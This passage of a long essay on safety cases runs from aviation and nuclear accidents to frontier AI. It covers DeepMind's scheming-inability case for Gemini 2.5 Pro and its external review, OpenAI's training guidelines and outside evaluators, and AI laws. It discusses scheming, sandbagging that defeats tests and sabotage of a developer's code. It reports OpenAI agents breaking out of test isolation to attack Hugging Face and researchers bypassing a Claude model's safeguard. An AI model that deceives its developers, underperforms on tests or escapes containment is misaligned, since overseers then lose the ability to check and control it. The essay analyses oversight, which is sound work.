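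The hazard list included the fire as H73. BAE Systems never assessed it properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". BAE Systems left 40 per cent of all the hazards open, and Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The project team then rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. According to Army Technology, the project team's leader later said that the team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

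The argument from 30 safe years was also much weaker than it sounded. By the rule of thumb for clean records, 30 years without such a fire exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one every ten years for the whole fleet. The record covered several configurations, because the hot pipe dated from about 1969, a further hot duct from about 1979, and the permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment from about 1989. By 2004 the fleet had flown with all three for about 15 years, which is enough to exclude only rates above about one fire every five years. The aircraft were also getting older and flying more demanding missions.

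In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that none of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrods had helped write the safety case, and few of them knew it existed. They were the people most likely to know where fuel leaked.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

The larger engines on the 737 MAX tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push it back down. MCAS read the angle between the wing and the oncoming air from one sensor at a time. If the reading was too high, the software moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to lower the nose. If the pilot corrected this and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

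Boeing had listed unwanted activation of MCAS as a hazard. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser movement, correct it at once, and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, allowed such assumptions. On this basis Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

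The hazard's class determined how reliable the system had to be. The usual guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could therefore have 30 major failures a year. To keep the resulting crashes to one in a billion flight hours, pilots would have to recover from all but 1 in 10,000 of these failures. If Boeing had classed the hazard as catastrophic, the ban on single faults would also have applied, so one faulty sensor could not have been allowed to trigger the hazard.

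Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. A real sensor failure also shook the pilot's control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the test left out most of what would confuse a crew.

In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure, and the two accidents killed 346 people. The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew switched off the electric stabiliser controls and landed safely. The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and that none of the crews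 responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are a tiny sample, and investigators chose them because of the crashes, but two losses in three flights are very hard to reconcile with a recovery rate of 9,999 in 10,000.

The NTSB found the fault in the assessment, and according to its announcement of the recommendations, the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The NTSB also found that the problem was not limited to Boeing. The FAA and the industry had jointly reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. For 17 years, manufacturers could keep assuming that pilots would respond correctly without a reliable way to test the assumption.

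### Which mistake needs which remedy?

The accidents share some mistakes, and most involve more than one, but separating the mistakes helps because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Mistake | Clearest example | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| A scenario missing from the approved analysis | Early hydrogen from a small leak at Three Mile Island | A list drawn from risk studies and operating experience as well as the fixed accident |
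| A known scenario dismissed or postponed | The 15.7-metre tsunami at Fukushima | A deadline for resolving new evidence, with cheap protection in the meantime |
| A wrong assumption inside a listed scenario | The pilots' response to MCAS | A realistic test with every alarm that the failure would set off |
| A case written to confirm a conclusion | The Nimrod | A reviewer whose job is to find a reason to ground the aircraft |

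The safety analyses for the Nimrod and the 737 MAX already listed the relevant hazards, so adding more scenarios would not have helped. At Fukushima, a better estimate of the tsunami's height might not have helped unless someone had been required to act on it. More honesty at Boeing would not have shown how a crew behaves when the control column is shaking and several warnings are active.

Somebody had described the danger before each of these accidents, and before the Piper Alpha fire. This is only a modest reason to doubt that unimaginable events cause most disasters, because investigators search the files for warnings after a disaster, and a large organisation's files contain warnings about many things that never happen. A manager who received the Babcock & Wilcox memo in 1978 did not know that it would matter more than the other warnings.

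A fairer test would be to take every warning from a given year, including the ones that came to nothing, and check whether the organization had a sensible way of sorting them. TEPCO and the NRC would probably still do badly, because TEPCO had a specific number from its own engineers and the NRC had both a risk study and a near miss at a similar plant.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

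Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the Nimrod's problem is built into the method. She argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to trust that evidence and explain away whatever conflicts with it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Designers already believe in their design, so a safety engineer who sets out to support it will mostly repeat what they have thought of. She thinks the engineer should instead try to show how the system could cause harm.

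Haddon-Cave had found much the same fault in military safety cases. He wrote that they tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, and so became "self-fulfilling prophesies". He recommended calling them "risk cases", but he did not want to abolish them. In his 2017 speech he called them "invaluable" when people use them properly.

Practitioners generally reply that bad safety cases are to blame, not safety cases as such. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, had listed seven traps in 2008, three years before Leveson's paper. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which explains why a known defect is acceptable so that nobody has to redesign anything. Another is a shortage of people with the skill to challenge the argument rather than write it. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid wanted a case to argue that "the risks are controlled"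 and to point out where they are not. Other practitioners go further and ask whoever writes the case to record every serious doubt in it, along with the evidence that answers it, so that the argument is challenged before anyone accepts it.

This reply is partly convincing. The people responsible for the Nimrod ignored their own safety plan and barely used their independent adviser, so the accident is weak evidence about carefully written safety cases. Confirmation bias also occurs without safety cases. Boeing carried out a hazard assessment, which starts from what could go wrong, much as Leveson recommends, but it still tested the pilots under conditions that favoured its assumption.

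But good advice alone has a poor record. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, investigated a fatal train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London and reported from 2001 onwards. He found that companies had written railway safety cases mainly to comply with regulations. He also heard that some relied on outside consultants and that auditors checked the paperwork rather than the substance. The Nimrod team began work in 2001 and made the same mistakes. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, the current British manual for military air safety cases, includes a sensible chapter on these pitfalls, but it is also advice.

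The burden of proof makes the problem Leveson criticises harder to avoid. An applicant that must prove safety has a strong reason to argue for it, and may lose its licence if it volunteers a serious doubt. The challenge therefore probably has to come from someone who gains nothing from approval. At Skull Valley it came from the State of Utah. On the Nimrod, QinetiQ was nominally the independent adviser but lacked independence of mind, and its approval falsely reassured the project team.

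### What four disasters leave out

The Three Mile Island accident was outside the approved analysis, yet it released very little iodine. The President's Commission put the release at 13 to 17 curies, less than a millionth of the about 22 million curies that stayed in the cooling system, the containment and storage tanks. The containment survived the hydrogen burn, although its designers had built it mainly to hold the steam from a large pipe break. Designing for one fixed accident therefore protected the public against a different one, as defenders of bounding cases would expect.

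The old release calculation was also more pessimistic than what happened in this accident. TID-14844 assumed half the iodine released from the fuel would stay airborne. Four days after the accident, only about 0.3 per cent of the iodine in the containment building was in the air, because nearly all of it had dissolved in water.

The barriers did not work perfectly, though. Between 2.4 million and 13 million curies of noble gases escaped, mostly through pipes that carried reactor water out of the containment into a neighbouring building. Some of the iodine filters there had lost part of their capacity, and the NRC had waived a required test of one set. The small release does not prove that a large enough margin makes the choice of accidents unimportant, because the barriers at Fukushima depended on cooling, which the tsunami also disabled.

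Successes also rarely lead to an inquiry. The operator of the Tokai Daini plant, further down the coast from Fukushima, had raised the wall around its seawater pumps after a new tsunami estimate. In 2011 the tsunami that hit Fukushima rose above the height of Tokai Daini's old wall but not the new one. Workers had not finished sealing one section, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators. The other two kept running and the reactor cooled down safely. Far fewer people have heard of Tokai Daini than of Fukushima.

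Investigators can learn how one analysis failed from an inquiry, but they can't learn how often such failures occur. Suppose 100 plants have safety cases of equal quality and one plant has a disaster. Investigators will find faults in that plant's documents, but they would probably find similar faults in many of the other 99. Someone would have to read the other plants' documents too to know whether the faults cause accidents.

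### Do safety-case regimes reduce accidents?

The evidence for and against safety cases is weak. Buhl and colleagues reported that practitioners mostly believe safety cases help, but these practitioners chose to work with them. Recorded oil and gas leaks on British offshore platforms fell in the years after the industry began writing safety cases. Leaks are useful evidence because they are common enough to count and a large one can cause a disaster. But after Piper Alpha the industry also had a new regulator, better equipment and badly frightened managers, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of safety cases.

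Touzet and colleagues attribute part of the great improvement in nuclear and aviation safety to risk modelling, by which they mean building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and harm. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence for safety cases. They distinguish safety cases from risk modelling and warn that a safety case cannot replace a thorough search for scenarios. Aviation became very safe largely without British-style safety cases, through certification rules, accident investigation and a huge amount of flying experience.

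Disasters are too rare to show directly whether a safety-case regime works. Suppose an industry used to have one disaster every 20 years on average, and a new regime halves that rate. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is then e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. If the regime had no effect, the chance would be e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be only about 1.6 times as likely at the halved rate as at the old one, and it would take about 60 such years to exclude the old rate with 95 per cent confidence. One disaster soon after the regime began would be equally weak evidence against it. The loss of XV230 four years after the Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory is damning evidence against the aircraft's safety case, but much weaker evidence against the policy.

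Researchers could test Leveson's claim without waiting for disasters. They could give several teams the same design with a dozen hidden hazards, ask half the teams to argue that it is safe and the other half to show that it is dangerous, and count the hazards each team finds. A third group could test the practitioners' remedy by writing a safety case knowing that a rival team would be paid for every hazard the group missed.

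## Which scenarios do AI safety cases analyse today?

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, also have to choose which disasters to analyse. They have no obvious equivalent of the large pipe break. The same model can write a poem, repair software or help plan an experiment, and its developer can't know what millions of people will ask it to do.

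Developers usually begin with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm and how. For example, a novice might use the system to make a biological weapon, or the system itself might put flaws into its developer's code. Each threat model covers a family of scenarios. The developer can then argue that its safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the system is safe because it lacks a capability needed to cause the harm (an inability argument).

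An inability argument is the closest AI equivalent to a claim of physical impossibility, such as that a crane with a 5-metre lift can't drop a load 10 metres. An engineer can measure the crane's lift directly, but an AI developer has to infer a model's limits from its poor test results, while others at the same company are working to improve its performance.

### Risk domains and capability thresholds

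METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the early policies of three developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three developers promised tests designed to bring out everything a model could do, and set conditions for halting development or deployment if their safeguards were inadequate.

These tests cover a few risk domains, which each developer chooses. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (people could not already cause the harm with older tools), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI chose to track biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five other domains, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), became "research categories", for which OpenAI was still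 developing threat models and tests. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and dealt with it through its rules on model behaviour and political use, and through misuse investigations.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds for each domain it tracks. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new routes. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

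The NRC's frequency cut-offs remove rare accidents from an existing analysis, whereas a capability threshold determines when a developer has to address a whole domain of risk. It is closer to the quantity limits that determine which chemical plants the EPA's worst-case rule covers. Those limits are easier to apply, though, because a plant can measure how much chlorine it holds. Someone has to judge from test results whether a model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and experts could reasonably disagree.

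Measurability is a questionable criterion. It makes sense for a threshold, since a company can't promise to act at a level it can't detect. But it can also excuse a developer from dealing with dangers it hasn't learned to measure, much as the NRC left out sabotage at Limerick. OpenAI's research categories partly address this problem by keeping such dangers on a list.

OpenAI's 2025 framework is already dated. In August 2026, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely written in 2023. Later that year, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed capability limits for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits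 partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text.

A perplexity limit, like the fixed release in TID-14844, would be hard to bargain over. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, since they come from its internal code. Perplexity measures a model's general capability, so someone would still have to work out which accidents a model at the limit could cause.

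### What a systematic search would add

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) looked at how developers find hazards. The developers' published frameworks mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but none described a systematic method. A workshop can work very well if the right people attend, but nobody can check afterwards which questions they forgot to ask.

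Mylius proposed a method called STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which engineers already use for aircraft, cars and railways. It comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases. An analyst goes through four stages:

- list the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them;
- draw a diagram of every controller, human or automatic, with the commands it gives and the information it gets back;
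- ask how each command could be unsafe, because nobody gives it, because it does harm when someone gives it, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts for the wrong length of time;
- work out what could cause each of these failures.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company can suspend a model that customers are using. The engineer might fail to suspend it when it starts giving out dangerous instructions, suspend it while a hospital depends on it, suspend it a day late, or restore it before anyone has fixed the fault. The analyst then asks why each of these could happen. For example, the engineer might act late because the alert went to someone on holiday, a cause that experts at a workshop on biological weapons might never discuss.

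Mylius applied STPA to one published AI scenario and concluded that the method can find causes an unstructured analysis may miss. A single application can show that STPA finds plausible causes, but not how many of them a good workshop would have missed. Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects that, had they been known at the start, would probably have allowed Google to prevent at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but an important defect is easier to recognise after it has caused an incident.

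STPA can't guarantee a complete list either, because the analyst checks every command on the diagram but misses any controller left off it. But a reviewer can check the diagram and tables line by line, and a developer that used STPA could explain how it searched for scenarios. That explanation is the start of a completeness argument, the part of a safety case meant to show that no important scenario is missing.

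### The EU's compulsory topics

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes part of the choice away from developers. The Code is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must always assess four risks from their most advanced models:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
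- loss of control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

They must also follow a structured process to look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. For every risk they identify, they must develop "appropriate" scenarios. They then use the scenarios to model the risk, and estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

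This is much closer to Kaplan and Garrick's three questions than a capability threshold is. But the Code doesn't set a number of scenarios, a level of detail, or a frequency below which a developer may drop a scenario. The developer also proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. So the developer must cover the topics on the compulsory list but chooses which accidents to analyse, as if a chemical regulator told every plant to consider fires without specifying which tanks to include.

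Even a list of topics can make a difference. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the Code made harmful manipulation a compulsory topic. The two topics overlap a great deal. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Under the new framework, OpenAI assesses models it has released to the public, but assesses models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight.

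### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The argument is about scheming, in which a misaligned model (one whose aims conflict with its developer's intentions) covertly pursues those aims. DeepMind's top claim was that the model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Supporting this claim doesn't require showing that the model's aims are good, which would be harder.

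Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument and then criticised it. In outline, DeepMind reasoned as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running.
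2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these capabilities.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. To support the first, DeepMind cited earlier research and its own threat modelling, which covered sabotage of the company's code, research and decisions. It also compared the model to an employee, arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. To support the second premise, DeepMind tested the model on tasks meant to stand in for real scheming.

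The second premise looks as if it has a safety margin, because the model must have both capabilities to be dangerous. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance, for each capability, that the model has it despite failing the tests. If the two errors are independent, the chance that it has both is 1 in 100. But suppose there is also a 1 in 20 chance that a single cause, such as sandbagging, spoils both sets of tests and hides both capabilities. The chance then becomes

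0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.06

or about six times as high. The two tanks on one slab had the same weakness. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, and they recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both capabilities instead of at least one.

### What the outside reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create. They also followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

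Barrett and colleagues called the three threat models a useful starting point, but found that DeepMind had not shown that it followed a recognised method for finding hazards or explained why three were enough. The reviewers therefore wrote their own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, and some of these needed neither stealth nor situational awareness.

In one example, an engineer lets an AI coding assistant change the settings of a system that customers rely on. The change passes its automated checks and a colleague approves it. Later, under ordinary load, it sets off a chain of failures that cuts off payment companies, airlines and hospitals. The only capability this scenario requires of the assistant is writing code. In another example, the model is not misaligned, but staff hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice a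 fault.

The top claim of DeepMind's safety case doesn't mention scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded it broadly on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whatever the cause. DeepMind needs more than three threat models to support a claim that broad. It could fairly object that these scenarios are accidents, since it states repeatedly in the text that the case is about scheming. Narrowing the top claim to scheming would exclude most of them.

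DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself, but a model in use has tools, stored memories, instructions from staff and monitoring software around it. The reviewers described such a system with 11 components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one of them. This weakens an inability argument because the rest of the system can supply what the model lacks. For example, a model that can't work out where it is running may find the answer in a document an employee has given it.

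DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or wrote it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is rather harsh if it was only research.

The reviewers were more favourable about the test results. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show either capability on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers thought this period needed a firmer basis, because situational awareness and the planning ability behind stealth also make a product more useful, which gives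 developers a reason to improve them.

### How strong are the two counterexamples?

DeepMind had supported its claim about stealth by saying that people under ordinary oversight "cannot cause severe harm". Barrett and colleagues responded with two software failures in which nobody at the company responsible was hiding anything. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

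DeepMind had not given a threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers counted a single incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was less than half the financial threshold, while the losses from the CrowdStrike outage were well above it. DeepMind could still object that an outage engineers can repair is not what it meant by severe harm, which it had described in another paper as enough to "significantly harm humanity".

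DeepMind's premise, taken literally, is disproved by the CrowdStrike failure, in which people under ordinary oversight did cause severe harm. DeepMind presumably meant that people can't do so deliberately, which an accident doesn't directly refute. A saboteur has to find a weakness in the controls, whereas an accident can hit one by chance. Even so, a reviewer who mistakenly approves a faulty update would probably also approve one with the same fault planted deliberately. A saboteur who needs only one such approval may not need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

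The CrowdStrike failure therefore gives good reason to doubt that the stealth threshold is set at the right level. But it is weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused a disaster, because it happened at another company with different controls and was not caused by an AI model. DeepMind could fix the argument by describing the actual controls on the model's work and testing whether they would catch a harmful change that looks like a mistake.

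DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project began, and the reviewers invited it to comment on a draft near the end. The main text of the review doesn't mention a reply. DeepMind had already raised at least nine of the reviewers' objections in its own paper, including that AI systems can act faster than people and that its comparisons with human performance relied on very few people. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers complained that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They attributed these gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular, and praised it for publishing the case at all.

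### Safety cases before training

DeepMind's case was about a finished model, but a model can also do harm during training. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it, as well as to deploy. In July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test whose isolation was supposed to contain them. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that the incident made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions had been too weak.

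On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documents "should be required" before a developer continues any such run for a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star". OpenAI says the new and complex behaviour that appears at each level of capability makes it difficult to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

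The guidelines have three pillars, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. For example, developers should:

- avoid rewarding a model for completing a task by cheating;
- track whether it recognises that it is in a test, and set a level at which training stops;
- attack their own containment to find gaps;
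- keep records of what the model did that nobody can alter.

These measures are sensible, but the guidelines group them by safeguard rather than by the accidents they address. A nuclear engineer would want to know which accidents each safeguard must withstand and which other safeguards might fail at the same time. The guidelines also don't cover the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company.

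OpenAI also said that several senior managers should review each safety case and that each should be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Under the guidelines, the managers responsible for the training should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Giving each manager a veto is stricter than a majority vote, and Judge Lam's view of the casks at Skull Valley would have prevailed under such a rule. But all the managers work for the company that wants the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put developers "miles ahead" of present practice.

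By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides the company's work into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it can advance to the next stage.

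The stages amount to three configurations, and OpenAI relies on different protections in each. During research, it depends mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet be confident how the model will behave. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gets more access, OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and controls in the surrounding system. This addresses one of the criticisms of DeepMind's case, because OpenAI has to reassess the model and its safeguards when the setting changes. OpenAI also now avoids relying on containment alone.

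The reviews are less independent than the one a British offshore operator must pass. OpenAI writes that its internal advisory group "may" review the decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees them.

### Outside reviews so far

Few outsiders have examined an AI company's safety argument in detail, and Feakins and colleagues describe the debate about AI safety cases as "nascent". The closest work Barrett and colleagues knew of was METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published in October 2025 and March 2026. The later review covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Barrett and colleagues had much less contact with DeepMind than METR had with Anthropic, so they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing a system description that DeepMind could have given them.

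OpenAI is trying an arrangement that gives outside organisations more access. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI describes this work as "complementing our safety cases". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will focus on the largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training.

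Apollo's assessment is the closest to a review of a safety case, because it starts from claims and tests them. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

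Apollo can check the third claim against records of what models have done, which distinguishes it from everything in DeepMind's case. A clean record would be limited evidence, for the same reason that the Nimrod's 30 safe years were. All four claims concern models that work against their developers, so Apollo could confirm them all without examining a CrowdStrike-style accident.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full-time, that is about 24 person-months, six times the effort of the DeepMind review. But thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal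 just because a finding is unfavourable. If evidence is removed, Apollo may explain how that affects what readers can judge for themselves.

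## Who must prove what under AI laws and proposals?

OpenAI chose its own outside reviewers, and it decides what to do with their findings. A law can take such choices away from a developer, though most AI laws so far take away few of them. Four questions help compare these laws. Must the developer show that a model is safe before releasing it? Who chooses which dangers to analyse? Who can stop a release? If nobody can tell whether the model is dangerous, can the developer still release it?

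### State laws and the duty to publish

American state AI laws mostly require developers to publish a plan for managing risk, not to show that the plan works. A developer could follow its plan and still fail to prevent an accident, just as the operator of the two tanks could inspect the slab every year, as it announced it would, and still lose both tanks at once.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Within that definition, the developer sets its own thresholds and picks its own scenarios.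 No state official can block a release. Most of these duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of that amount.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thinks California was right to choose a light law, but he describes its main weakness in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He reports that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a cursory, "barebones" framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Even the better frameworks are thin by the standards of older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per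 cent. The scores measure documents, so a company with a poor framework might still have careful engineers, but a regulator who has only the document can't tell.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bullock calls its transparency duties substantially identical to California's. The state's financial regulator will have some power to write detailed rules, so it could in theory require fuller frameworks, but Bullock doubts that it could regulate Californian software companies very closely.

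Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires developers to have their compliance independently audited every year from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. The developer pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to end up competing over who causes their customers the least trouble, because the state lacks the means to supervise them. Confirming that a company followed its framework also doesn't show that the framework is any good.

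The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which makes a company disclose its risks and leaves the public to judge them. The comparison describes the law well, but it also exposes a problem with relying on disclosure. Investors in a risky mine choose the risk and bear the loss, whereas the victims of a biological attack would not have chosen the risk, and few of them would have read a safety framework.

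### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The EU's voluntary code names topics that a developer must consider, and the developer chooses the scenarios within them.

The Act does put one burden of proof on developers. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission can reject an unsubstantiated argument, and the duties then apply. This process determines which models the rules cover, not whether a covered model is safe.

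A developer needs no approval before releasing a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test the model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the evidence about a model is inconclusive, the Commission would struggle to justify a recall. It could still fine the developer for assessing the risk badly, since it would only have to show that the assessment was inadequate, which is far easier than showing that the model is dangerous. The possibility of a fine gives the developer a reason to investigate.

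However, the lawyer Stijn Huijts has found that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market. It may therefore not cover incidents that begin in a developer's own tests, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

### Halting a model in the United States

No American statute sets out who must prove what before the federal government halts an AI model. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the commerce secretary placed it and a second model under export controls, according to TechCentral, using a law meant for physical goods. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. The government did not have to persuade anyone before imposing the controls. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious, since weaker rival models could do the same things, but it had to switch both models off worldwide for between two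 and three weeks.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico reported in October, would make the government go to court. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the procedure:

1. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department assess a developer and its models from time to time. The developer may pay them, but not according to the result.
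2. If they find an imminent risk of a listed kind, they must report it to the department within 72 hours.
3. The department may ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency may halt it.

The judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described a broader Anthropic proposal that covered any "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and included a fourth danger, AI that automates its own research. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill represents the June proposals, but by these accounts the bill is narrower.

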